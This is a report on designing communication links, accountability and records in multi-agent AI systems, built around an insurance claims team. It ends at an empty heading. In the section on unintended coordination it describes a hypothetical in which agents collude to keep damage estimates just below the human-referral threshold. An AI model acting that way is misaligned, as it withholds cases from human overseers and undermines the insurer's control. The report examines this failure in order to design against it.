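# Designing communication structure in multi-agent AI systems for accountable decisions

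## Agent teams, communication structures and accountable decisions

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents whose combined work produces one result, such as a computer program or a ruling on an insurance claim. Its designers must decide which agents may send messages to which others, what form the messages take, and who makes the final decision. These choices affect how good the system's decisions are, whether anyone can later find out why a decision went wrong, and whether the agents start adjusting to one another in ways that nobody planned. Economists have studied much the same problem in human organizations since the 1950s, and a good part of their theory applies to software agents.

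### Agents, and reasons to use several

Current AI agents combine a large language model with software that lets the model act. The model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, writes a step to take, such as a database search. The software, called scaffolding, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

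Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, define an agent by its starting instructions, its conversation record and its ability to use tools. The conversation record makes communication a design problem, because nearly all the information an agent has about the case at hand is in its instructions and its record, which together form its context. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have quite different information, and each can get what the other has read only through a message or a shared file.

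One model could often read the whole file by itself, so splitting the work among agents needs a reason. Giving each agent its own context keeps a long invoice from crowding out a policy clause. Several agents can work at the same time. An agent can have a tool or a specialized model that the others lack, and a designer can give only one agent access to the payment system. Agents can also check one another's work. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026), which looks at insurance work, notes that some agents may make up for failures in others, but warns that language-model agents have no inherent training in collaboration.

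Some evidence supports that warning. Cemri and colleagues ran seven open-source multi-agent systems, found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%, and report that the gains over a single agent are often minimal. Their models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but one of their cases is still instructive. A supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The second agent had the app's documentation, which specified a phone number instead. Although the agents were free to share this information, the second agent did not pass it on and the supervising agent did not ask, so the logins kept failing.

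### Five communication structures

A communication structure is the set of rules that sets out which agents may send messages to which others, when and in what form, and who makes the final decision. Its smallest part is the link, a one-way permission for one agent to send messages to another, so a conversation between two agents requires two links. Five basic structures cover most of what designers build.

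| Structure | Who may send to whom | A plain example | Links among five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nobody | Five agents each label the same photograph, and a simple program counts the votes | 0 |
| Chain | Each agent to the next one only | One agent transcribes a call, the next translates the transcript, and so on to a final summary | 4 |
| Hub | Every agent to and from one coordinating agent | A coordinator hands parts of a research question to four searching agents and merges their answers | 8 |
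| Peer-to-peer | Every agent to every other, with no coordinator | Five agents criticize one another's sales forecasts before they settle on one | 20 |
| Shared board | Every agent to a common space that all can read | Programming agents post open and finished tasks in one file | No direct links, but each entry can reach four other agents |

With *n* agents, the chain has *n* − 1 links, the hub has 2(*n* − 1), and the full peer-to-peer structure has *n*(*n* − 1). A team of ten therefore has 9, 18 or 90 links, respectively.

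The hub pattern is common in writing about insurance. *LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (2025) describes an orchestrator that splits a request into subtasks, sends them to specialized agents and combines their results. Working systems tend to mix patterns, though. In *Governing the Edge* (2026), a design for deciding whether and at what price to insure commercial property, the early agents form a chain in which one cleans up the application and the next extracts its fields. After a compliance check, a pricing agent and an agent that looks for gaps in coverage work in parallel, and another agent assembles an audit trail. Agents on the insurer's own machines read the raw application but may pass only anonymized scores to agents in the cloud.

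Who decides is separate from the pattern of links. A coordinator may collect all the messages but leave the final decision to another agent or a person. The term "deciding agent" refers to whichever of them makes that decision. Cemri and colleagues give an example from ChatDev, a system in which agents play the officers of a software company. The agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. Changing the workflow to give the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%.

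Different structures also seem to fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two case studies of agent teams that had to produce a probability. In a team whose members criticized one another, pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In a chain, the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate. Single cases do not show how often either failure happens, but both are easy to imagine in an insurer's claims department.

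### A team that decides claims

An insurer might handle household claims with five agents. The document reader extracts facts from the claim form, invoices and photographs. The policy checker compares the claim with the customer's policy. The damage estimator estimates the cost of the loss, and the fraud checker searches earlier claims and outside records for signs of deception. The deciding agent then pays the claim, refuses it, or refers it to a named claims officer employed by the insurer.

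Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a multi-agent system that started in Australia in July 2025. It handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent watches over data security. Other agents check the coverage, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud and calculate a payout. An audit agent then summarizes the agents' decisions for an employee, who decides on the payment. The steps before the employee's review take less than five minutes in total.

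In Nemo, only a person can approve a payment, while the deciding agent in the five-agent team can pay or refuse by itself. Insurers use both arrangements. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and routes uncertain cases to human experts. The communication structure still matters when a person is in charge. If Nemo's employee relies on the audit agent's summary, the employee's decision won't account for facts the summary omits.

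### Three aims that pull apart

The insurer wants good decisions: valid claims paid in the right amount, invalid ones refused, and doubtful ones referred. It also wants traceability, which means that when a decision turns out to be wrong, someone can find the agent and the step that caused it. Finally, it wants to avoid unintended coordination, in which agents adjust to one another in ways the designer neither specified nor foresaw. A decision is accountable when it is traceable and a named person or organization must answer for it.

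Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and the claim includes a dishwasher. In a sparse design, each of the four specialists sends one report to the deciding agent and receives no messages, which takes four links. In a dense design, the specialists also send one another their draft findings before they report, which adds twelve links for a total of sixteen.

The dense design lets each agent use more facts. If the invoice shows that the customer bought the dishwasher after the leak, the document reader can tell the damage estimator, which then leaves the dishwasher out of the estimate. In the sparse design, the estimator includes the dishwasher, and the deciding agent has to notice the conflict between the two reports.

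Suppose that the document reader has misread the date. In the dense design, the fraud checker raises a warning, the estimator cuts the estimate, and the deciding agent sees two reasons for doubt that look independent but both come from one misread digit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies this as "propagation and contagion", where an error or a wrong belief spreads along the links, and treats it separately from miscoordination such as a botched handoff. In the sparse design, the deciding agent would have received the wrong date alongside an estimate that the error had not affected.

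The error is also harder to find afterwards in the dense design. To learn why the estimate was too low, an investigator has to examine one agent turn in the sparse design, the estimator's report, but five in the dense design, because the report could reflect the estimator's own draft and the three other drafts that reached it. The influence set of the final decision (all earlier turns that could have affected it through some path of messages) grows from four turns to eight, and each further round of drafts adds four more.

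Counting turns requires a record of them. According to *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), an execution record should hold the messages, the inputs each agent received, changes to stored data, and receipts for actions. The paper also notes that a missing record is not evidence that nothing happened. Good logs make the dense design easier to investigate, but they don't shrink the influence set.

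Unintended coordination is the least visible of the three problems, since it may not show up in any single claim. In one hypothetical case, the agents keep notes from one claim to the next, and the deciding agent refers every claim above a certain amount to the claims officer. The fraud checker mentions in its messages that smaller claims close faster. After some months, the damage estimator's figures cluster just below the threshold. Nobody told the estimator to do this, and each estimate looks defensible, but the officer sees fewer and fewer of the claims the threshold was meant to catch. Such a pattern counts as collusion if it serves an aim of the agents involved and works against the insurer's objective.

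Fewer communication links give agents less opportunity to collude, but removing every link would not rule collusion out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites laboratory and market studies in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level. Adding a link does not always improve decisions either, as the case of the suppressed minority view suggests. The aims of improving decisions and limiting collusion therefore tend to conflict, but how strongly depends on the link.

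### Theories of teams and of organizations

Two bodies of theory deal with these choices. Team theory studies who should know what when all members share one objective, while organizational economics allows members to have their own objectives.

Team theory began with the economist Jacob Marschak, who published "Elements for a Theory of Teams" in 1955. Roy Radner wrote a doctoral thesis on team decisions the following year, and their book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, came out in 1972. They studied what is now called a team problem, in which several decision-makers share an objective but hold different information. The information structure describes who knows what at each decision.

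In the 1980s the theory moved into AI by way of robotics. Hager and Durrant-Whyte (1986, online 2013), in *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, treated a robot's sensors as members of a team. A stereo camera is good at finding where things are overall but often misses horizontal edges, for example, and a touch sensor on the gripper is good at finding exactly those. In their notation θ is the true state of the world, and member *i* receives the information

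zᵢ = ηᵢ(θ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where a₁ to aᵢ₋₁ are the actions of the members who moved earlier. The member then follows a decision rule δᵢ and takes the action aᵢ = δᵢ(zᵢ). The functions η₁ to ηₙ together make up the information structure, and a team utility L(θ, a₁, …, aₙ) scores the combined result. For a given information structure, the task is to find the decision rules with the highest expected L. Comparing those best scores across information structures then shows which one serves the team best, and by how much. In the claims team, θ is what really happened in the kitchen, a message from the fraud checker is one of the actions, and a new link changes η for the agent that receives it.

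Hager and Durrant-Whyte also simulated robots that chased others across a field with obstacles. When each robot used only its own information, the team could miss chances to cooperate. When a central executive picked the target and the members followed no matter what, pursuers were lost on the way. A mixed arrangement let a robot depart from the team's plan to avoid an obstacle. This was a first trial rather than a measurement, but it is an early example of a decision that designers of agent teams still face about how much to centralize.

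The newest use of the theory is for language models. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a test environment that poses legal, financial, medical and programming tasks as team problems in Marschak and Radner's sense.

An insurer can give all its AI agents the same instructions, but they may still have different objectives. Hadfield and Koh partly accept the argument that a shared objective is a safer assumption for software than for people, since designers might remove the temptation to shirk, a classic obstacle to teamwork in human firms. But training shapes agents' behavior in ways their builders can't fully specify or inspect, so, in their words, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Developers also tend to train agents on narrow goals. A fraud checker rewarded for every case of fraud it reported would have a different objective from an estimator rewarded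 for accurate prices, even if both had the same instructions.

Team theory is still useful when agents pursue different ends, because it gives an upper bound on performance. With the same information and links, such agents cannot on average serve the insurer better than agents that follow the best possible rules for the insurer's objective. If a structure performs badly even with agents that follow those rules, better incentives won't fix it.

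Some researchers go further and treat agent teams as organizations. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable individuals through their structure, and that AI systems should do the same, using compartments that limit what each agent sees and adversarial review. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group of agents with a goal, whether people or programs, has to solve the same universal problems of organizing. Its evidence is an existing classification of failures in 1,642 execution traces, the same number as in Cemri and colleagues' collection. The paper finds that these failures sort "almost perfectly" into the universal problems.

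The fit between these failures and those of human firms is suggestive. Cemri and colleagues themselves attribute 44.2% of the failures to system design and 32.3% to misalignment between agents. In one case, a login failed because no agent passed on the right username, a kind of mistake also familiar in offices. Still, sorting failures after the fact is a much easier test than predicting them, and broad categories can fit almost any failure. The INSEAD paper also leaves open which solutions will work for AI agents, and those that work in human firms may well not. For instance, a second opinion is a standard remedy in human organizations, but Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent are likely to make correlated mistakes, so a second opinion from the same model may be much less useful.

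## Setting who must answer for which decision

When a customer complains about a refused claim, someone at the insurer has to explain the refusal. The first step in designing a communication structure is to decide who. For each decision the system makes, the designer writes down who answers for it, to whom, and which records that person will need to explain it. The designer does this before linking the agents, because the links determine what can be recorded.

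Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, adopt a definition by Mark Bovens, for whom accountability is a relationship: someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but customers and regulators have no useful way to impose consequences on it. The name on the list therefore has to belong to a person or an organization. For the claims team, the list might start like this:

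| Decision | Who makes it | Who answers for it | To whom | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or refuse a claim | Deciding agent | Head of household claims | The customer, then a complaints body or a court | The four specialists' reports, the documents behind them, the policy wording |
| Settle a referred claim | Claims officer | Claims officer | The same, and the head of household claims | Everything the officer saw |
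| Mark a claim as suspicious | Fraud checker | Head of fraud investigation | The customer and the auditors | The earlier claims and outside records that the agent matched |
| Set the amount above which claims go to the officer | Head of household claims | Head of household claims | The insurer's board | Every past amount, with its date and reason |
| Add or remove a link between agents | System designer | A named system owner | The auditors | Every version of the structure, with test results |

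The last two decisions are easy to leave off because people make them rarely, yet each one affects every later claim.

### The problem of many hands

A list of names helps little if everyone on it can truthfully say that they did only a small part. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. A wrongly refused claim also has many contributors, including the engineer who wrote the fraud checker's instructions, the company that supplied the model, and the manager who set the referral amount.

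In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) asks two questions about each person. Did their action, or their failure to act, help cause the outcome? And could they have done otherwise, or did they act in ignorance or under compulsion? Thompson prefers this approach to simply blaming individuals, which can punish people who couldn't have prevented the outcome, or blaming only the organization, which makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused.

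The cause of a decision is hard to identify when more than one report was enough to produce it. Suppose the fraud checker wrongly flags a claim, the policy checker wrongly reports that the policy has lapsed, and either report is enough for a refusal. If a report is a cause only when the refusal would not have happened without it, neither report is a cause, because the deciding agent would have refused the claim on the other one alone. Thompson avoids this result by counting an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. Both reports then count, and the people who answer for each have something to explain. To apply this test, an investigator needs every report the deciding agent received, including any it did not cite.

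Thompson argues that ignorance of a particular mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. A head of claims couldn't have known that an agent would misread the date on one invoice, but should expect some misread dates among thousands of claims.

Even after all this, the individual mistakes may not account for all of the harm. Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for monitoring the organization's structure and for changing it, or recommending changes, when it is defective. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because inside knowledge often comes from colleagues. In the claims team, the system owner in the table's last row has this job. The owner has to know the claims department well, but the owner's pay shouldn't depend on how fast claims close. Thompson illustrates the proposal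 with large organizational failures, such as the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, but does not test whether such overseers reduce failures.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Naming a person can also put the blame on someone who had little control over the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which this happened to human operators of automated systems. The operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

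One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automated system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but points out that the control room's designers, the plant's managers and the regulators had all shaped what the operators could know and do.

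In this report's terms, part of the problem was a missing link, because information the machine had did not reach the people with the authority to act. An insurer can easily build a system with the same flaw. If a claims officer has two minutes per referral and sees only a one-paragraph summary, the officer signs the decision but has very little control over it.

A similar gap can open between agents. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, writes that an orchestrating agent has "nominal authority but limited visibility into sub-agent reasoning", while the sub-agent controls its own task but lacks the wider context. Suppose the fraud checker reports only "high risk" and a score. The deciding agent holds the decision right but can't judge the score, and the fraud checker, which has the evidence, has no record that the customer has since sent a corrected invoice.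 In economists' terms, the deciding agent has formal authority, while the fraud checker has much of the real authority. Since neither agent can answer for a wrong refusal, the human closest to the decision is likely to be blamed.

The insurer can either give the officer the evidence, time and power to change the result, or name someone else to answer for the decision, such as the manager who chose to let the fraud checker send only scores.

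### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties on records and human oversight, but most of them cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

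The claims team is probably not high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not household claims. The three main articles are still a useful model for a designer, and an insurer that also uses agents to price health cover will have to follow them.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified the results. For other uses, the appliedAI Institute explains that what to record depends on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 does not mention messages between agents.

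The oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require a system to be designed so that the people in charge can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. An officer who sees only a summary would struggle to meet several of these conditions.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so this duty may not apply if an outside company runs the fraud checker and keeps its logs. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep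 the logs with the documentation those rules require.

Guidance has so far done little to fill the gap on messages. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that they cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties is still to follow. The AI governance company Enzai reports that the draft does treat agents as a single high-risk system when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting a task among five agents would not avoid the duties.

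*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists transparency across chains of actions by several parties as one of the compliance problems specific to agents.

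One official framework, the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, does address interacting agents. According to a policy brief by Nugteren, it lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate in their models. But the code is for the companies that build the models, and an insurer can't assume that their tests cover its own combination of agents, links and instructions.

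### Recording what each agent may do

Solozobov proposes a more specific record, called delegated attribution. Each time an agent delegates a task, the system would record the task, its constraints, the limits of the receiving agent's authority, and which agent produced which part of the result. Shared identifiers would link each agent's record to that of the agent that gave it the task.

In the dense design for the burst-pipe claim, where the specialists exchange drafts, the document reader misread the dishwasher's purchase date and the damage estimator cut its estimate as a result. Comparing the invoice with the document reader's report would reveal the misread date even without delegated attribution, so Solozobov goes too far in calling attribution impossible without such records. The record of limits helps show whether the estimator should have acted on the date at all. If its task was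 to price the damage and leave questions of coverage to the policy checker, it overstepped.

But that limit would also have stopped the estimator from leaving out a dishwasher that the customer really bought after the leak. A better instruction might be to report two figures, with and without the dishwasher, and give the reason for the difference.

Delegated attribution would not reveal the estimates that drift to just below the referral amount, because the pattern appears only across many claims. Each record would show an authorized task, respected limits and a plausible figure. Records can also be wrong. Solozobov points out that a complete trace can still contain false information, and that wrongly approved cases often leave no sign of error. Few customers will report an overpayment, though they may appeal a wrong refusal.

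Solozobov also acknowledges that language models can give reasons that had no influence on their output. Software therefore has to confirm what it can, such as whether the policy checker opened the policy. An outside supplier may refuse to provide the records. The proposal is only an analysis, since nobody has yet built and tested it.

Solozobov's starting point is also too pessimistic for the claims team. The paper rates four types of system by how many of six kinds of evidence each produces without extra logging. Rule-based systems produce five, mixtures of rules and machine learning three, machine-learning models with human reviewers one, and multi-agent systems none. These ratings are one author's judgments, and the multi-agent category excludes tightly constrained agents with fixed patterns of delegation. The claims team has fixed roles and links. The insurer can also get some of the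 benefits of a rule-based system by putting the referral amount in ordinary code instead of the deciding agent's instructions.

### Splitting the work but not the signoff

According to Hydari and Muzaffar, how much work an organization can hand to outside AI services depends on how hard the output is to verify and whether responsibility for it can move to someone else. Extracting data from documents is easy to hand over, because the customer can check the output against the originals and the provider can offer a warranty. Signing off an audit is harder to hand over, because the conclusion is worthless without its evidence and a responsible professional. Many services combine both kinds of work. For instance, a company can buy a risk score for a supplier, but it should keep control of the decision to approve that supplier and the evidence for it.

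Applied to the claims team, the theory suggests that the insurer could buy in the document reader and perhaps the fraud score, but should keep the decision to pay or refuse, along with the evidence for it. Buying in the document reader is riskier than it first appears, because a misread date can lead to a wrongful refusal. Checking a date against an invoice takes little effort, but someone has to do it. Hydari and Muzaffar make an exception for extraction that directly supports a regulated conclusion.

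The theory limits how far the insurer can hand over responsibility, not how many agents it can use. The designer can divide the work as finely as they like among five agents under the insurer's control, as long as the evidence stays together. The argument is conceptual, and its examples are meant as illustrations, not tests.

Their second idea, rule debt, applies even if the insurer builds everything itself. Rule debt builds up when business rules move from managed systems into informal instructions for agents. One of their examples is a prompt that specifies when to escalate a claim. If the referral amount appears in two agents' instructions and a manager updates only one, the insurer has two policies and may not notice. Each of these rules needs an owner, a version history and a test.

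### Requirements a designer can check

These duties and proposals are only useful if someone can tell whether a system meets them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. The following would be a reasonable start for the claims team.

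| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every decision has one named owner | Pick 20 closed claims at random and look up who answers for each decision in them |
| The message log is complete | Rebuild everything the deciding agent received, using only the log |
| Every agent has written limits | Give an agent a task outside its limits and see whether the software blocks the result |
| Every rule in an agent's instructions has an owner, a version and a test | Compare the instructions in use with the register of rules |
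| No more than eight earlier agent turns can influence a final decision | Count the turns on every path of messages that leads to the decision |
| A person who did not build the system can reconstruct a decision within one working day | Time someone doing it, without warning the team |
| The claims officer can see the evidence, change the result and stop the system | Plant errors in practice claims and count how many the officer catches |
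| Mistakes come to light even if nobody complains | Recheck a monthly sample of paid claims against the original documents |
| Logs outlast the period in which customers can complain, and last at least six months | Retrieve the log of the oldest claim still open to complaint |

The law does not prescribe the limit of eight turns or the single working day, so the insurer would have to set both to suit its own claims. A shorter deadline for answering complaints would require faster reconstruction. Eight turns allow the specialists one exchange of drafts before they report, so a designer who wants a second exchange has to show that it improves decisions enough to justify a higher limit.

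## Calculating which agents need to hear from which

In simple cases, designers can use team theory to calculate exactly how much another link would improve decisions. Real agent teams are too complicated for this calculation, but the simple cases show which links tend to be valuable and why designers can easily misjudge them.

### The formal team problem

Agent *i* again observes zᵢ and takes the action aᵢ = δᵢ(zᵢ), where δᵢ is its decision rule, and θ is the true state of the world. It is easier here to count losses than utility, so let c(θ, a₁, …, aₙ) be the team's loss. The designer then chooses the rules that minimize the expected loss

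J(δ₁, …, δₙ) = E[c(θ, δ₁(z₁), …, δₙ(zₙ))].

The designer has to choose all the rules together, before any agent has observed anything, because the best rule for one agent depends on what the others will do.

*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) classifies a team problem as dynamic if at least one agent's action affects what another agent observes, and as static otherwise. Most of the difficulties below come from dynamic problems.

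### Improving one agent at a time

The obvious way to find good rules is to optimize one agent's rule at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. Tuning a team by rewriting one agent's instructions after another is roughly the same procedure. The resulting rules δ\* are person-by-person optimal, meaning that J(δ\*) ≤ J(β, δ\*₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative rule β for that agent, where δ\*₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' unchanged rules.

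The best possible set of rules always passes this test, but some poor ones do too, as Malikopoulos notes in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021). In an example from *Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019), two agents each choose a non-negative number, and the loss is the larger of the two. Suppose the numbers are the days each agent takes over its part of a claim. If both take ten days, neither can speed up the claim alone, because the customer still waits for the other. The same is true whenever both take the same number of days, so there are infinitely many person-by-person optimal pairs, but only zero and zero is best for the team.

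Communication can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the fraud checker leaves invoice dates out of its reports because the deciding agent ignores them, and the deciding agent's instructions don't cover dates because no report contains them. Changing only one of the two agents would then achieve nothing.

In 1962 Radner found conditions that rule this out. The problem must be static, and each action must be a number, or a list of numbers, that can take any value. The loss must be smooth and convex in the actions. Convex means that the loss halfway between two sets of actions is never greater than the average of their two losses. Radner's original version also has technical conditions, including that the expected loss stays finite when the rules change slightly. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls this assumption restrictive, and Krainak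 and colleagues later relaxed Radner's version of it. When all the conditions hold, rules that no agent can improve by a small adjustment of its own are optimal for the whole team. If the loss is strictly convex, they are also the only optimal rules.

The waiting-time example breaks the smoothness condition because the larger of two numbers has a kink where the numbers are equal, and all the bad solutions lie there. The invoice-date example is dynamic, since what the fraud checker writes determines what the deciding agent observes. The theorem also doesn't cover the claims team's final decision, because the options to pay, refuse or refer aren't points on a continuous scale. It fits choices of amounts or dates better.

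### A worked example with two agents

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It meets Radner's conditions, so the losses can be worked out exactly.

After a pipe bursts, a plumbing agent books the plumber and a flooring agent books the floor layer. Let t₁ be the best date for the plumber and t₂ the best date for the floor layer, each measured as a deviation from the usual schedule. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The plumbing agent sees t₁ and chooses the date a₁, and the flooring agent sees t₂ and chooses a₂. The loss is

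(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + q(a₁ − a₂)².

The squared terms for t₁ and t₂ penalize visits on the wrong date. The last term penalizes any departure from the usual gap between the visits, and *q* sets how much the gap matters.

With no link, the plumbing agent's best forecast of a₂ is its average, zero. It therefore minimizes (a₁ − t₁)² + qa₁², which gives a₁ = t₁/(1 + q). The flooring agent does the same with t₂. At q = 1, each agent moves its appointment only halfway from the usual date to the best one, because going further risks a bad gap. The expected loss is 2q/(1 + q), which is 1.000 at q = 1.

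Adding a link that sends t₁ to the flooring agent changes both agents' best rules. The flooring agent can work out a₁ from t₁ and the plumbing agent's rule, so it chooses a₂ = (t₂ + qa₁)/(1 + q), a compromise between its own best date and the plumbing agent's actual date. The plumbing agent has learned nothing new, but its best rule becomes a₁ = t₁(1 + q)/(1 + 2q) because the flooring agent will now adapt to its choice. At q = 1, the plumbing agent moves two thirds of the way to t₁ instead of half. The expected loss is q/(1 + q) + q/(1 + 2q), which is 0.833 at q = 1.

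With links in both directions, each agent sees both dates. At q = 1, the best rules are a₁ = (2t₁ + t₂)/3 and a₂ = (t₁ + 2t₂)/3, and the expected loss, 2q/(1 + 2q), is 0.667.

| How much the gap matters (*q*) | Loss with no link | Loss with one link | Loss with both links | Value of each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.288 | 0.909 | 0.379 |

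Each link is worth q²/[(1 + q)(1 + 2q)] and should exist only if it costs less than that. If one unit of loss costs the insurer $30, a link is worth about 23 cents per claim at q = 0.1, $5 at q = 1 and $11.36 at q = 5. The agents know the same things in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much their actions need to fit together.

A designer can easily overlook the change in the sender's rule, and one who adds a link without revising that rule will tend to undervalue the link. If the plumbing agent kept going halfway after the designer added the first link, the loss at q = 1 would be 0.875, and the link would seem to be worth 0.125 instead of 0.167.

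The two best dates may also be related, since both depend on how long the kitchen takes to dry. Let *r* be their correlation, keep q = 1, and assume that the dates are jointly Gaussian. For static teams with Gaussian information and a quadratic loss, the best rules are linear. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) gives the equations for finding them. With no link, the plumbing agent's rule becomes a₁ = t₁/(2 − r).

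| Correlation (*r*) | Loss with no link | Loss with both links | Value of both links together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.033 | 0.062 |

Strongly correlated agents have little to tell each other, but the value of linking two agents doesn't fall steadily as their correlation, *r*, rises. It peaks at 0.357 when *r* is about 0.27, and at *r* = 0.5 it is the same as at *r* = 0. The formula is ⅔ × (1 − r²)/(2 − r). The factor 1 − r² is how much of the other agent's date remains unknown, and it hardly drops at first. The factor 1/(2 − r) is how strongly each unlinked agent acts on its own date. It rises immediately, because a correlated agent will probably move the same way, and acting more strongly makes the remaining uncertainty more harmful.

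The two links remove a third of the loss at r = 0 and 65% of it at r = 0.95, but the absolute reduction is less than a fifth as large at r = 0.95 because there is much less loss to remove. The designer should therefore compare the absolute reduction, rather than the percentage, with the cost of the links.

### Choosing links under a budget

Larger teams have many possible links, and *Information Structure Design in Team Decision Problems* (Summers, Li and Kamgarpour, 2017) formalizes the choice among them. Let *V* be the set of all links the designer could add, and let J\*(S) be the team's expected loss when it has the subset *S* and uses the best rules for it. The task is to choose the *k* links that minimize J\*(S).

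Trying every combination of links works for small teams. The four specialists in the claims team have 12 possible links among themselves, so there are 495 ways to choose four. A team of ten has 90 possible links and about 5.7 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Summers and colleagues therefore use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the link that lowers the loss most, recalculating after each addition, until it has *k* links. That takes 42 calculations instead of 495 for the claims team, and 855 for the team of ten.

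The method was tested on several hundred random problems, small enough to check every combination, in which four agents shared a budget of four extra observations out of eight. The greedy choice matched the best one in about 80% of them and was 25% worse in the worst case. These were static problems with Gaussian information and quadratic losses, so the figures don't carry over directly to language models.

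Even in that setting, the greedy method has no guarantee, because links can be worth more together than apart. In an example from Summers and colleagues, two agents both see one quantity that matters and neither sees another. Showing the missing quantity to either agent alone lowers the loss by 0.5. Showing it to both lowers the loss by 2.0, because the agents do best when they act alike, and an agent has to hold back when it has information the other lacks. If there were also a third link worth 0.6 on its own and a budget of two links, the greedy method would take the 0.6 and then one of the 0.5s, for a total of 1.1, and miss the pair worth 2.0.

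Starting with all three links and removing the least useful would help in this case. Dropping the third link loses 0.6, while dropping either member of the pair loses 1.5, so the pair would stay. Removal has no general guarantee either, but trying both adding and removing links catches some of the mistakes of each.

Judging agents one by one is no better. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) treats teams of AI systems as team problems and includes an exactly solvable model. In that model, a partnership can be useless or never err, even when its members' individual statistics are identical in both cases. In the dishwasher claim, for example, neither the invoice date nor the date of the leak reveals whether the customer bought the dishwasher after the leak, but together they settle the question. An accuracy score for each agent wouldn't show that the agents holding these two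 dates need a link.

Some links also place a greater burden on the system than others. Summers and colleagues note that their method adapts easily to links with different burdens and a limit on the total. For an accountable system, the burden of a link should include computing time, delay, the extra turns an investigator would have to examine, and the risk that the agents start to coordinate in unplanned ways. The designer has to set these values because the calculation can't supply them.

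### When an action is also a message

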